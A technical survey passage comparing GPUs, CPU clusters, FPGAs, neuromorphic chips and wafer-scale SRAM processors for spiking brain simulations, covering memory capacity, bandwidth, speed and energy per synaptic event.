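| 2023 | GeNN | 1 RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.07 |

GeNN is a simulator for GPUs, developed mainly at the University of Sussex.

Adding nodes sped up NEST surprisingly little. In 2018, quadrupling the number of nodes made it less than twice as fast and increased the energy used per event by 70%. In 2022, adding a second node increased the speed by about a quarter. Senk and colleagues note that a cluster of 35 FPGAs has reached a real-time factor of 0.05, and that NEST takes longer just to pass spikes between nodes than the cluster takes to run the whole simulation.

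Memory bandwidth doesn't seem to limit the GPU results either. The model produces about 0.96 billion synaptic events per simulated second, so the fastest GPU run handled about 3.5 billion events per second of real time. If each event moves 72 bytes in the worst case (8 for the synapse and 64 to read and write a burst in the target's input buffer), the traffic comes to 0.25 terabytes per second, a quarter of the RTX 4090's bandwidth.

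The short time steps suggest a better explanation. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, a simulated second has 10,000 steps, and GeNN finished each in 27 microseconds. An average step has only about 25 spikes, but the GPU must still launch several operations and wait for each to finish. These fixed costs probably take up much of the 27 microseconds. Launch overhead also slows single-user text generation on a fast GPU.

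Scaling up GeNN's 0.074 microjoules per synaptic event gives a very rough estimate of 7.4 megawatts for the reference network at biological speed, compared with about 20 watts for a brain. A real cluster would need more, because GeNN's figure comes from a single GPU that exchanges no spikes with others.

### The macaque visual cortex on 32 GPUs

Golosio and colleagues tested a network too large for one chip by simulating 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex in NEST GPU. Each area is modelled as a patch of one square millimetre with a natural density of neurons and synapses, for a total of 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. They used 32 V100 GPUs because each had only enough memory for one area. Eight newer GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each could hold the whole model.

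The real-time factor averaged 15.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7 over ten runs. It varied because the model's activity comes in bursts.

Each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds therefore took about 1.5 milliseconds to compute. GeNN needed 0.18 milliseconds per step for the single microcircuit on the same type of GPU. The macaque model gives each GPU about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit, which would account for roughly 0.46 milliseconds at similar firing rates and leave about a millisecond unexplained. The comparison is loose because the simulators and firing rates differ, but most of the extra time probably goes to exchanging spikes and waiting for the busiest area. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in simulating large networks of simple neurons on both CPUs and GPUs.

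Their main advance was to build the network faster. An earlier version of the program built it on the CPU and copied it to the GPU, which took 686 seconds. The new version builds it directly in GPU memory in 55.5 seconds. For connections between GPUs, the sender and the receiver both need a list of the neurons involved. Each generates the same list by running the same random-number generator from the same seed, so they don't need to exchange messages.

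This made little difference to the speed of the simulation itself, which previously had a real-time factor of 16.0. But it matters to researchers using the model, because 686 seconds is longer than it takes to simulate 40 seconds of activity.

### Up to 1,024 GPUs, and a projection for JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues also ran a random network on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Any neuron in the network could connect to any other. Each A100 GPU held 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses. Each neuron received 11,250 connections and fired about eight times per second. The largest run used 1,024 GPUs to simulate 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses.

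Each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory, which allowed at most 25 bytes per synapse, including its share of everything else the program had to store. The tables that match remote neurons to their local targets took up much of this space. The program can keep some of these tables in the CPU's memory, which frees GPU memory but slows the simulation. In the estimates for larger machines, only the one of four such settings that used the least GPU memory still fitted at 4,096 nodes, or 16,384 GPUs.

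The computing centre's rules prevented runs on more than 256 nodes. For larger sizes, Golosio and colleagues had four processes build their shares of a network as if thousands of others were doing the same. This showed how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take, but not how fast the simulation would be, because no spikes travelled through these partial networks.

The projection for JUPITER, an exascale machine at Jülich, has the same limitation. Golosio and colleagues expect that it could hold 2×10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about the size of the human cortex, with a separate record for every synapse. The memory estimate is plausible. According to Bode's *JUPITER and its applications*, the machine has about 6,000 nodes with four Grace Hopper chips each. Each chip would hold about 4.2 billion synapses in 96 gigabytes of fast memory, which allows about 23 bytes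 per synapse, close to the amount used on Leonardo.

Speed is a bigger worry if the wiring is random. In the scheme used on Leonardo, every GPU receives the ID number of every neuron that fired and then looks for local targets. On JUPITER, a neuron with 5,000 randomly placed targets would reach less than a fifth of the 24,000 chips, so most chips would receive its spikes needlessly. At eight spikes per neuron per second and four bytes per spike, each chip would receive 640 gigabytes for every simulated second, which would take 26 seconds over its 200-gigabit-per-second network link. At one spike per neuron per second, it would take about three seconds, and much less if neurons were also placed by brain area. Golosio and colleagues suggest using direct messages between neighbouring regions and group messages only for long-range connections.

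JUPITER is running, and Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* confirms its place near the top of the rankings. But as of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from a cortex-sized NEST simulation on it. The Jülich team's paper describes what would become possible, and its largest actual simulation had about a fortieth as many synapses as a cortex-sized one. An article in Futurism nevertheless gives the impression that the team had already demonstrated a simulation at that scale.

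### Human-sized networks and a detailed mouse cortex

Two other teams have reached the human neuron count. The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. It averaged only about 560 synapses per neuron, half as many as the reference network and far fewer than the several thousand of a typical mammalian neuron. The program sends spikes in two stages to reduce traffic between GPUs. According to Golosio and colleagues, it doesn't store information about individual synapses.

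The 2026 run on LineShine had about twice as many synapses. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery as mainly memory-bound, and their tests support this. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast HBM and 512 gigabytes of slower DRAM. Moving the synapses, or the index used to find them, into HBM made delivery faster, and moving both helped most.

The arithmetic rate is consistent with that, since the simulation sustained 24.4×10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1.1% of the peak of the nodes it used. LineShine is the fastest computer in the world on Linpack, a test dominated by dense arithmetic, at 2.198×10¹⁸ operations per second. On HPCG, which mostly reads sparse data from memory, it performs 22×10¹⁵, or 1% as many, according to Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*. By this measure, a spiking brain model behaves much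 like other sparse problems.

Communication limited speed when each node had less to compute. The full network ran almost four times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608, with 94% efficiency. A network half the size ran at only 71% efficiency on 18,432 nodes, because the calculations were too short to cover the time spent sending spikes.

Feng and colleagues don't state how long a period of brain activity they simulated, a serious omission in a paper about performance, because readers can't calculate the real-time factor without it. The main calculation took about 2,900 seconds. If it simulated one second of activity, it was slower than the K computer's 2013 run, though it had ten times as many synapses. If it simulated a minute, the real-time factor was about 48.

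The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku had only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. That is about the same number of synapses as the macaque model, but it used 145,728 nodes instead of 32 GPUs because it simulates each neuron in detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that the model divides each neuron's branching shape into many compartments and calculates the ion flows and voltage in each. On average, a node handled 62 neurons and about 180,000 synapses, compared with 4.7 million neurons and 5.4 billion synapses per node on LineShine.

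Synapse storage is unlikely to have been a problem with so few synapses per node, yet the run reached only an estimated 7.3×10¹⁵ operations per second, less than 2% of the nodes' theoretical peak. More detailed neurons require more arithmetic, but the program must also read and write more variables at every step, so it doesn't necessarily use the processor more efficiently. If a brain emulation needs this level of detail, it would probably need a much larger machine than the reference network's 500 chips.

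### Recomputing synapses instead of storing them

If a simulator chooses its connections with a random-number generator, it doesn't have to store them. Each time a neuron fires, the simulator can restart the generator from the same seed to get the same targets, weights and delays. Izhikevich used this method in 2005 for a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors.

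James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, who develop GeNN, adapted the method to GPUs in 2021 and called it procedural connectivity. It suits GPUs well because they have so much spare arithmetic capacity. GeNN used it to run the macaque model, with all 24.2 billion synapses, on a single GPU. Golosio and colleagues needed 32 V100s, or eight newer GPUs, to run the same model with stored synapses.

By a rough estimate, recomputing a synapse can be faster than reading it from memory. A common random-number generator needs a few dozen operations per number, so generating a synapse's target, weight and delay might take 100 operations. A gaming card that performs 83 operations per byte fetched could do about 660 in the time it takes to fetch an eight-byte synapse. Procedural connectivity almost eliminates the storage for synapses but may leave much of the memory traffic, because the program still has to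 add each weight to the target neuron's input buffer, which can mean moving a whole burst of memory in each direction.

Feng and colleagues built a similar method into their simulator. In the test where a more compact index cut memory use by 35%, also recomputing the synapses raised the saving to 78%, with a negligible effect on running time. They present it as a way to fit a whole brain into memory, but don't state outright that the full-size run relied on it.

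Like Izhikevich's program, these simulators cannot recompute learned weights, or a wiring diagram measured in a real brain, because no seed generates them.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. Senk and colleagues note that replacing all the weights between two populations in the microcircuit with their average leaves the standard measures of its activity unchanged. The model's weights are not learned, so no particular weight matters. A machine could therefore do very well on the benchmark even if it could not store any learned weights. Senk and colleagues ask researchers to declare any such restriction in their machines.

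As a compromise, a program simulating a network that learns but keeps its original wiring could recompute each neuron's list of targets and store only the weights, in the same order. This takes one byte per synapse, the figure assumed for the reference network. To simulate a brain that grows new synapses and removes old ones, the program would also need at least a record of those changes.

None of the three human-sized runs had synapses that could learn. The runs are good evidence that general-purpose computers can handle the spikes of a human-sized network, but weaker evidence about the memory traffic of a network that has learned something.

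### Whether hardware or data holds back brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues argue in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth hold back mammal-sized simulations, and the runs with simple neurons mostly support this. The macaque model needed 32 GPUs to fit in memory, and the full human-sized network needed at least 4,608 LineShine nodes. Spike exchange limited the runs that spread the network thinly across processors. The report's summary gives too little weight to two delays that faster links would not remove: memory access within each node, which Feng and colleagues found to be the main bottleneck in delivering spikes, and the waiting that accounts for much of NEST's communication time.

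Zanichelli and colleagues regard data as a bigger barrier to emulation than hardware, and the LineShine model illustrates this. It divides the brain into 19,968 small volumes and uses brain scans to set the strength of the connections between each pair. The scans provide at most 400 million measured numbers for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses. The rest is filled in at random. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain, and they describe the shortage of detailed recordings as a key challenge.

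The LineShine nodes in the full run together have about 10.6 petabytes of memory, which is already enough to hold a measured human wiring diagram. A diagram with 10¹⁴ synapses would take up half a petabyte at five bytes per synapse, or three petabytes in a format as wasteful as NEST's, but nobody has one to load. Models built for neuroscience are also far smaller than the record-setting runs. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a NEST model of one human hemisphere that has 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses.

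Better data would not make the simulation faster, though. Simulating a year of learning in the macaque model would take the 32 GPUs 15 years, even if learning added no computation.

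## Neuromorphic chips that store connections beside the processors

Each small core on a neuromorphic chip stores the weights of its neurons' incoming connections in its own memory. This avoids fetching them from distant memory, which slows down general-purpose hardware, but each core has very little memory. The best-known machines handle this shortage differently, and some move the weights back off the chip.

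### How a spike reaches its targets

The SpiNNaker machines, developed in Manchester and Dresden, are the easiest to follow because small ordinary processors do most of the work in software. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe the second generation. Each chip has 152 cores, and each core has 128 kilobytes of SRAM for its program, neurons and weights. In a simulation with steps of one millisecond, a spike travels as follows:

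1. The firing neuron's core sends out a 40-bit packet. It contains a 32-bit number that identifies the neuron, but no list of destinations.
2. The chip's router compares this number with the entries in a table of about 16,000. Each entry pairs a pattern of bits with a set of outputs, which may be cores on the same chip or any of six links to neighbouring chips.
3. The router copies the packet to every output in the matching entry, and routers on the next chips do the same. This is multicast in hardware.
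4. At each target core, a small circuit adds the number to a queue in the core's memory without interrupting the processor.
5. At the next step, the core works through the queue. For each spike it finds the target neurons, reads the weights from its own memory and adds them to the neurons' input buffers. It then updates its neurons, and those that fire send out new packets.

Each core in Loihi 2, Intel's research chip, stores the destinations of its own neurons' spikes, so the network has no routing table. A message specifies the target chip, the target core and a position in that core's memory. In the FPGA machine built by Al Hafiz and Podobas, by contrast, the source core reads the firing neuron's synapse list from HBM and sends a separate packet for each synapse around a ring of cores, so a spike produces thousands of packets.

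### What local memory does and doesn't solve

Local memory gives these machines a very high total bandwidth. Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024 and installed at Sandia National Laboratories, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 140,544 cores. Intel puts its memory bandwidth at 16 petabytes per second. Each core has 128 kilobytes for synapses, according to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025), so the whole machine has about 18 gigabytes of synapse memory. At Intel's figure, it could read all of that memory roughly 870,000 times a second, while the reference chip can read its own memory 40 times a second. Scattered reads also waste less bandwidth, because SRAM does not have to deliver data in long bursts.

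At biological speed, though, the reference network fills a GPU's memory long before it uses up the bandwidth, and neuromorphic chips have far less memory relative to their bandwidth than GPUs do. All 1,152 chips in Hala Point together have less than a tenth of the memory of one reference chip.

The memory shortage limits the number of connections per neuron. SpiNNaker2 has no fixed maximum, but Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, found that a core has only about 92 kilobytes left for neurons and synapses. At one byte per weight, that is enough for about 1,000 neurons with 90 synapses each, or for 80 neurons with the reference network's 1,160 synapses each. The neurons' own data also takes up memory, so the actual limits are lower.

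Routing tables are another constraint. An entry in SpiNNaker2's table can ignore some bits of a neuron's number, so one entry can cover a group of neurons whose spikes go to the same places. If every source core needs one entry, the table can handle traffic from the cores of about 108 chips. Grouping suits a model like the cortical microcircuit, in which neurons of the same population have similar targets. A wiring diagram traced from a real brain is less regular, so the router must either use more entries or send some spikes to cores that don't need them.

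### Where different machines keep their weights

The table gives the makers' figures where they exist. "Synapses per neuron" is the average when all neurons are in use, and an operator who uses fewer neurons can give each more connections.

| Machine | Where the weights are | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Memory for weights | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth chip (2014) | SRAM in each core | 1 million | 256 | 34 MB | 0.07 W |
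| SpiNNaker2 chip | SRAM in each core | 150,000 | up to 90 | 14 MB | 1.25 W with all cores busy |
| Hala Point (2024) | SRAM in each core | 1.15 billion | 111 | 18 GB | up to 2.6 kW |
| Darwin Monkey (2025) | On the chips | 2 billion | 50 | — | 2 kW |
| BrainScaleS-1 wafer | In the synapse circuits | 200,000 | 215 | One circuit per synapse | up to 2 kW |
| DeepSouth (2021 plan) | HBM beside each FPGA | 10–20 billion | — | 2.7 TB | 38.8 kW |

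A chip can have many neurons but few synapses for each one. To fit a million neurons on IBM's TrueNorth chip, its designers limited each neuron to 256 inputs, which Wang and colleagues call unrealistic for models of real brains. Later chips relaxed this limit, but the average number of synapses per neuron has not improved. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in August 2025, has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. The university compared it to a macaque's brain, but its average of about 50 synapses per neuron is a small fraction of a macaque's.

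Hala Point's 18 gigabytes of memory leave just over one bit for each of the 128 billion synapses Intel reports. With one-byte weights, the machine holds about 18 billion synapses, or 16 per neuron, unless many connections share the same stored weight.

The first SpiNNaker kept its weights in 128 megabytes of DRAM packaged with each chip, and a core copied in the weights it needed whenever a spike arrived. SpiNNaker2 can have up to 8 gigabytes of external DRAM, but Scholze and colleagues say its software for spiking networks does not use that memory yet.

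BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, has no separate weight memory. Each neuron and synapse is an analog circuit whose voltages and currents follow the same kind of equations as those in biological neurons and synapses, but change about 10,000 times faster. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which has 384 chips on one uncut silicon wafer. An operator can join several neuron circuits into one neuron with up to 14,000 inputs, but this leaves fewer neurons on the wafer.

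DeepSouth, at Western Sydney University, stores its weights outside the processor chip. Intel's *Building a new kind of computer* describes the 2021 plan for 168 FPGAs, each with 16 gigabytes of HBM and 512 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The brief gives a theoretical peak of 86 trillion synaptic operations per second. This equals the FPGAs' total memory bandwidth at one byte per operation, so bandwidth sets the peak. However, the 2.7 terabytes of HBM could hold less than 3% of the reference network's weights. The design therefore arranges neurons in repeating columns and stores 2.1 million tables of connection patterns instead of a separate record for every synapse. This saves memory in the same way as recomputing synapses, and has the same weakness with individually learned weights.

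### How many machines the reference network would need

By Intel's synapse count, 781 Hala Point machines could hold the reference network, and they would draw about 2 megawatts. If each weight takes one byte, the network would need about 5,400 machines, which would contain 6.3 million chips and draw 14 megawatts. The limit is synapse storage, since 75 machines would have enough neurons.

A SpiNNaker2 machine that kept its weights in SRAM would need about 7.3 million chips. If the software could use the external DRAM, 573,000 chips would be enough, because the limit would then be the 150,000 neurons each chip can simulate in real time. Those neurons' synapses would take up 174 megabytes of the 8 gigabytes available, and reading them once a second would use about 3% of the DRAM's bandwidth. At 1.25 watts each, the 573,000 chips alone would draw about 0.7 megawatts.

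For this network, moving the weights out of the cores makes the machine 13 times smaller. It would still be almost nine times larger than the 10-million-core systems that Scholze and colleagues say the chip suits. The links between its chips would also require neurons to connect locally. If the neurons were connected at random, each chip would receive about 174 million spikes per second, nearly half of what its six links can bring in, and would also have to forward spikes addressed to other chips.

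BrainScaleS would need 2.3 million wafers to run the network, and would run it 10,000 times faster than a brain. The operator could not trade that speed for a smaller machine, because an analog circuit can represent only one neuron or synapse at a time, whereas a digital core can simulate many neurons in turn.

### A fruit fly's brain on Loihi 2

Wang and colleagues used the measured wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, whereas most large tests of neuromorphic chips use networks with random or regular wiring. They merged synapses that joined the same pair of neurons, reducing about 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. A typical neuron had a modest number of connections, but one had 10,356 inputs and another had 9,783 outputs.

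The first method worked like the GPU version of NEST, sending one message to each core that contained any of the firing neuron's targets. This reduced traffic, but the receiving cores' lists of connections took up so much memory that the network filled 20 chips, and any neuron with more than 4,096 inputs lost some of them.

The second method used less memory but increased traffic. Many of a neuron's inputs have the same weight, and since the weights never change, those inputs can share one stored entry. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the complete network fitted on 12 chips. However, a firing neuron had to send a separate message for every connection. The cores still used only 56% of their memory on average, because the programs that store each core's outgoing addresses reached their maximum size first.

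This is 1.25 million connections per chip, about one-ninetieth of the number implied by Intel's synapse count for Hala Point. The method would also fail in a network that learns, because inputs that share an entry could not change separately.

Wang and colleagues then compared Loihi 2 with Brian 2, a widely used simulator that ran on a conventional computer. In an experiment that stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, only a few hundred neurons became active. Loihi 2 simulated a second of activity in 0.054 seconds and Brian 2 took 4.4 seconds, so the chips were 82 times faster. When every neuron fired 40 times per second, they were only 2.4 times faster. The paper reports a range of about 3 to 350 times, but this comes from runs in which Loihi 2 used steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than Brian 2's.

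The test did not include a GPU, but a rough comparison with the fastest GPU run of the cortical microcircuit suggests that which hardware is faster would depend on how active the network is. That run needed 27 microseconds per step, much of it fixed overhead, so a GPU might take around 0.27 seconds for the sugar experiment, five times as long as Loihi 2. However, the 12 Loihi chips handled only about 100 million synaptic events per second when all neurons fired 40 times per second, compared with 3.5 billion in the GPU run.

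### The microcircuit race with custom machines included

The cortical microcircuit allows a more direct comparison because teams have run it on most kinds of hardware. The table adds the custom machines to the best CPU and GPU results. The figures up to 2023 come from Senk and colleagues.

| Year | Machine | Kind | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
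| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | Neuromorphic | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | Neuromorphic | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | GeNN, 1 Titan RTX | GPU | 0.70 | — |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 nodes | CPU | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | FPGA | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | GeNN, 1 RTX 4090 | GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | FPGA | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 2024 | 1 Agilex 7 | FPGA | 0.8 | 0.021 |
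| 2026 | 2 Alveo U55C | FPGA | 0.83 | 0.073 |

SpiNNaker's designers had planned for time steps of one millisecond, but the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the 2018 software had to slow the machine down twentyfold. GPUs and CPUs were much faster that year. In 2019, improved software and twice as many boards made SpiNNaker the first system to run the model at exactly biological speed. It completed every step on schedule, as a robot's controller would have to, which *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes from only finishing the whole simulation on time.

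The fastest hardware then changed several times. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) says that GPUs reached real time in 2021, and reports a faster result on CPUs. IBM's FPGA cluster then took the lead. Senk and colleagues write that GPUs regained it in 2023, but in their table the GPU simulator GeNN is slightly slower than IBM's cluster, while using a quarter of the energy. The same year neuroAIx, another FPGA cluster, ran the model 20 times faster than biology, and no later result in the table is close to that speed.

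The two fastest custom machines do not depend on storing weights inside the processor chip. IBM's cluster recomputes its synapses, while the neuroAIx cluster reads them from separate memory chips. The neuroAIx circuits access that memory directly and request synapse data before they need it, and long-distance links let spikes pass through fewer FPGAs. The record speed therefore comes more from hiding latency than from keeping the weights on the chip.

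Recent FPGA work has aimed at smaller machines. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, ran the microcircuit 25% faster than real time on a single FPGA, using less than 21 nanojoules per synaptic event. The chip's own memory was the bottleneck. Al Hafiz and Podobas ran half of the microcircuit on one FPGA at a real-time factor of 0.73. Spreading that half over their two connected FPGAs made it 1.43 times as fast but raised the energy per event from 49 to 84 nanojoules.

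They ran the same half-sized network on the Swedish supercomputer Dardel. One CPU node was faster than either FPGA arrangement, with a real-time factor of 0.43, but used 275 nanojoules per event. A single FPGA was more than five times as efficient, though its energy figure excludes the server that hosts the board.

#### Problems with the comparison

Energy figures from different papers are hard to compare. Senk and colleagues usually count all the energy drawn from the wall socket. They measured 0.284 microjoules per event for IBM's cluster, while Al Hafiz and Podobas list 0.783, an earlier worst-case estimate from data sheets. The figures also vary with the network being simulated. Researchers had reported 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules per event for SpiNNaker before anyone ran the microcircuit on it. The first microcircuit study reported 5.9, and the improved 2019 version still needed 30 times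 the lowest earlier figure.

Scholze and colleagues measured up to 12 million synaptic events per second on each SpiNNaker2 core, or 1.8 billion per chip. If the chip draws the same 1.25 watts as in a general processor test, each event would use 0.7 nanojoules, a hundredth of the GPU's figure. This peak performance warrants caution because the estimate covers only the chip, running at full load with time steps of one millisecond.

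The manufacturing process also affects speed. The first SpiNNaker chips have features of 130 nanometres, while the RTX 4090 belongs to the 5-nanometre generation. Senk and colleagues argue that the real-time factor should fall with the square of the feature size, because smaller features allow more transistors in the same area. CPUs and GPUs roughly follow this rule. By the same rule, SpiNNaker's design would beat all the CPU and GPU results if it were made with the newest process. This projection is optimistic, since delays between chips do not shrink with the transistors.

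The benchmark also leaves out the time and energy needed to load or build the network, and its synapses do not learn. Its main limitation is its small size. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* calls the microcircuit an upper bound on difficulty, because larger networks have sparser connections and are easier to simulate relative to their size. That is reasonable for connection density, but not for memory capacity or traffic between machines. The whole microcircuit fits on a single GPU, so it hardly tests the resources that a brain-sized network would exhaust first.

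BrainScaleS is missing from the table because the full model does not fit on a wafer. Schmidt and colleagues shrank it to 7,712 neurons with about 300 synapses each, less than a tenth as many per neuron as in the full model. The wafer handled 162 billion synaptic events per second at no more than 12 nanojoules each, assuming worst-case power of 2 kilowatts. That is more than eight times the event rate of neuroAIx, but the smaller network is much easier to connect. It used less than 6% of the wafer's synapses, partly because the wiring between circuits could not reach all of them.

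### When the links are the limit

The processors on the same wafer can work faster than their connections can carry data. All spikes entering or leaving the wafer pass through FPGAs around its edge, with one FPGA for every eight chips. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2016 that bypassed the neuron circuits. An FPGA sent spikes to a chip, which immediately sent them back, so any losses or delays came from the communication system.

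The link to each chip can deliver one spike every 56 nanoseconds, or 17.9 million per second. This would be more than enough for the chip's 512 neurons at biological speed. But the neurons run 10,000 times faster than biological ones, so the link can deliver only 1,786 spikes per second of biological time, or about 3.5 per neuron.

To test the links realistically, Vogginger and colleagues simulated a network of 500 neurons in NEST and replayed its spikes through them. The neurons fired 40 times per second on average, often in bursts. With 15 neurons assigned to each chip, almost every spike arrived. At 20 neurons the links lost 3% of the spikes, and at 40 they lost 13%, which badly distorted the network's activity. The loss at 20 neurons occurred even though the average load was less than half of the link's capacity, because bursts overflowed a buffer with room for only 16 spikes.

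Delays were also a problem. A spike took 230 nanoseconds to arrive, equivalent to 2.3 milliseconds of biological time, which rose to more than 10 milliseconds when the buffer was full. The software can correct for a known delay by sending prepared input early, but not for spikes that other neurons have yet to produce.

A firing rate of 40 spikes per second is high for a brain. At the reference network's rate of one per second, all 512 neurons on a chip would together send about as many spikes as 13 neurons did in the test. Incoming spikes are the harder problem. Each chip has about 112,000 synapses, and if every one received spikes from a different neuron on another wafer, the chip would need 63 times the link's capacity, so fewer than 2% of the synapses could have separate sources on other wafers. Connections within the wafer are much faster, and Schmidt and colleagues found that they could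 carry up to 250 spikes per second from each neuron. The wafer therefore suits networks that fit on it or that can be split into nearly independent pieces.

### Whether GPUs have kept pace

GeNN running on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, used an eighth as much energy per synaptic event as the first SpiNNaker and ran almost four times as fast. Energy is the measure that neuromorphic engineers care about most. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as efficient as its predecessor, which would bring it to roughly 0.06 microjoules per event, close to what the GPU had already achieved in 2023.

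The GPU benefits from a newer manufacturing process than the custom chips, but this hardly matters to someone choosing a machine today. GPU makers sell enough chips to pay for each new process, while a research group may use the same neuromorphic chip for a decade or more. General-purpose processors are also becoming more like neuromorphic ones. When NEST ran the microcircuit on a node with 128 CPU cores, each core handled only about 600 neurons, fewer than a SpiNNaker2 core can handle.

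The case for custom hardware is stronger where speed matters more than size. GeNN starts four GPU operations at every step of the microcircuit, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to launch. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, Senk and colleagues calculate that this alone prevents a real-time factor much below 0.1. Programmers may be able to lower that limit by combining the operations. A cluster running 100 times faster than biology would have one microsecond per step, and a message over a modern supercomputer network takes about half that. Senk and colleagues think custom machines could reach this speed with newer chips if their links also improve.

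Neuromorphic chips also suit small networks that must respond quickly. Nourse and Quinn built a spiking network to generate movement patterns for robots and ran it on one SpiNNaker2 chip. Each step took a hundredth to a thousandth of the time it took on conventional computers, and used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the energy. *A modality-aware benchmark reveals when spiking neural networks benefit edge sensing* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared spiking networks with ordinary ones on data from several kinds of sensor. The energy savings were smaller, ranging from 1.3-fold for ordinary images to 30-fold for sensors that report only changes, and the spiking networks tended to need more memory. The neuromorphic platforms in that study were simulated, so its results are better evidence about the networks than about the chips.

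The analog wafer's advantage is clearest in long experiments. Schmidt and colleagues ran their small microcircuit for more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. At GeNN's 2023 speed, a GPU would need over three months to simulate a year of the full-sized model. The main reason to simulate a year of brain activity is to study how synapses change with experience. The wafer's synapse circuits can change in this way, but the weights stayed fixed in this run.

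## Custom chips for artificial neural networks

A custom chip can still run short of memory bandwidth. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium keep their weights in HBM, just as GPUs do, and memory bandwidth limits them in much the same way. Other designers have tried to avoid fetching weights from separate memory chips. Some hold every weight in SRAM on the processor chip. Others do the arithmetic inside the memory, stack the memory on the processor, or build the weights into the circuit. Each design has a drawback, usually less memory capacity or weights that are harder or impossible to change.

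### Weights in on-chip SRAM

Like a neuromorphic chip, an SRAM chip for AI models spreads the weights over many small cores, each with its own memory. The operator loads the weights once, and after that only the layers' outputs travel between cores.

The American company Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. As Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, lithography machines cannot print a pattern larger than 858 square millimetres. Cerebras prints the same pattern 84 times side by side and runs wires across the gaps where a factory would normally saw the chips apart. SRAM takes up about half of the wafer and holds 44 gigabytes. Cerebras (2026) announced the newest version, the WSE-3T, in August. It is the same wafer as its predecessor running at twice the clock speed, so it has twice the memory bandwidth but the same capacity.

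NVIDIA's Groq 3, which uses technology from the start-up Groq, is a chip of ordinary size with 500 megabytes of SRAM. IBM's research chip NorthPole, which Dharmendra Modha and colleagues described in 2023, has 224 megabytes of SRAM and 256 cores. IBM later ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards, generating each token in less than a millisecond.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Full reads per second | Chips needed for 10¹⁴ bytes |
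|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (2023) | 0.224 GB | 13 TB/s | 58,000 | 446,000 |
| Groq 3 (2026) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (2024) | 44 GB | 21,600 TB/s | 490,000 | 2,273 |
| Cerebras WSE-3T (2026) | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 980,000 | 2,273 |
| Reference chip | 200 GB | 8 TB/s | 40 | 500 |

The WSE-3T can read its whole memory almost a million times a second, but the reference network uses each weight only about once a second. Storing the network would take 2,273 wafers, and running it would use about a millionth of their memory bandwidth.

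At the prices of Cerebras's previous systems, the 2,273 wafers would cost as much as about 34,000 Blackwell GPUs, 68 times the number needed to hold the network. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that 24 of those one-wafer systems cost as much as five racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, or 15 GPUs per wafer. Cerebras's new rack holds three wafers and draws 125 to 135 kilowatts (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*), so the machine would need about 100 megawatts at full load, compared with about one megawatt for 500 Blackwell GPUs in their servers.

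The extra bandwidth would also not make the network much faster than 40 times biological speed, which the memory of 500 reference chips could already support. Each wafer would hold about 38 million neurons. If each spike went to 10 wafers in 8-byte messages, each wafer would receive about 3 gigabytes per second at biological speed. A WSE-3T's external links carry 300 gigabytes per second. If half of that is for incoming data, the links would be full at 50 times biological speed. Latency sets a similar limit, because a message between wafers takes at least two microseconds and a spike may have to take effect within 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time.

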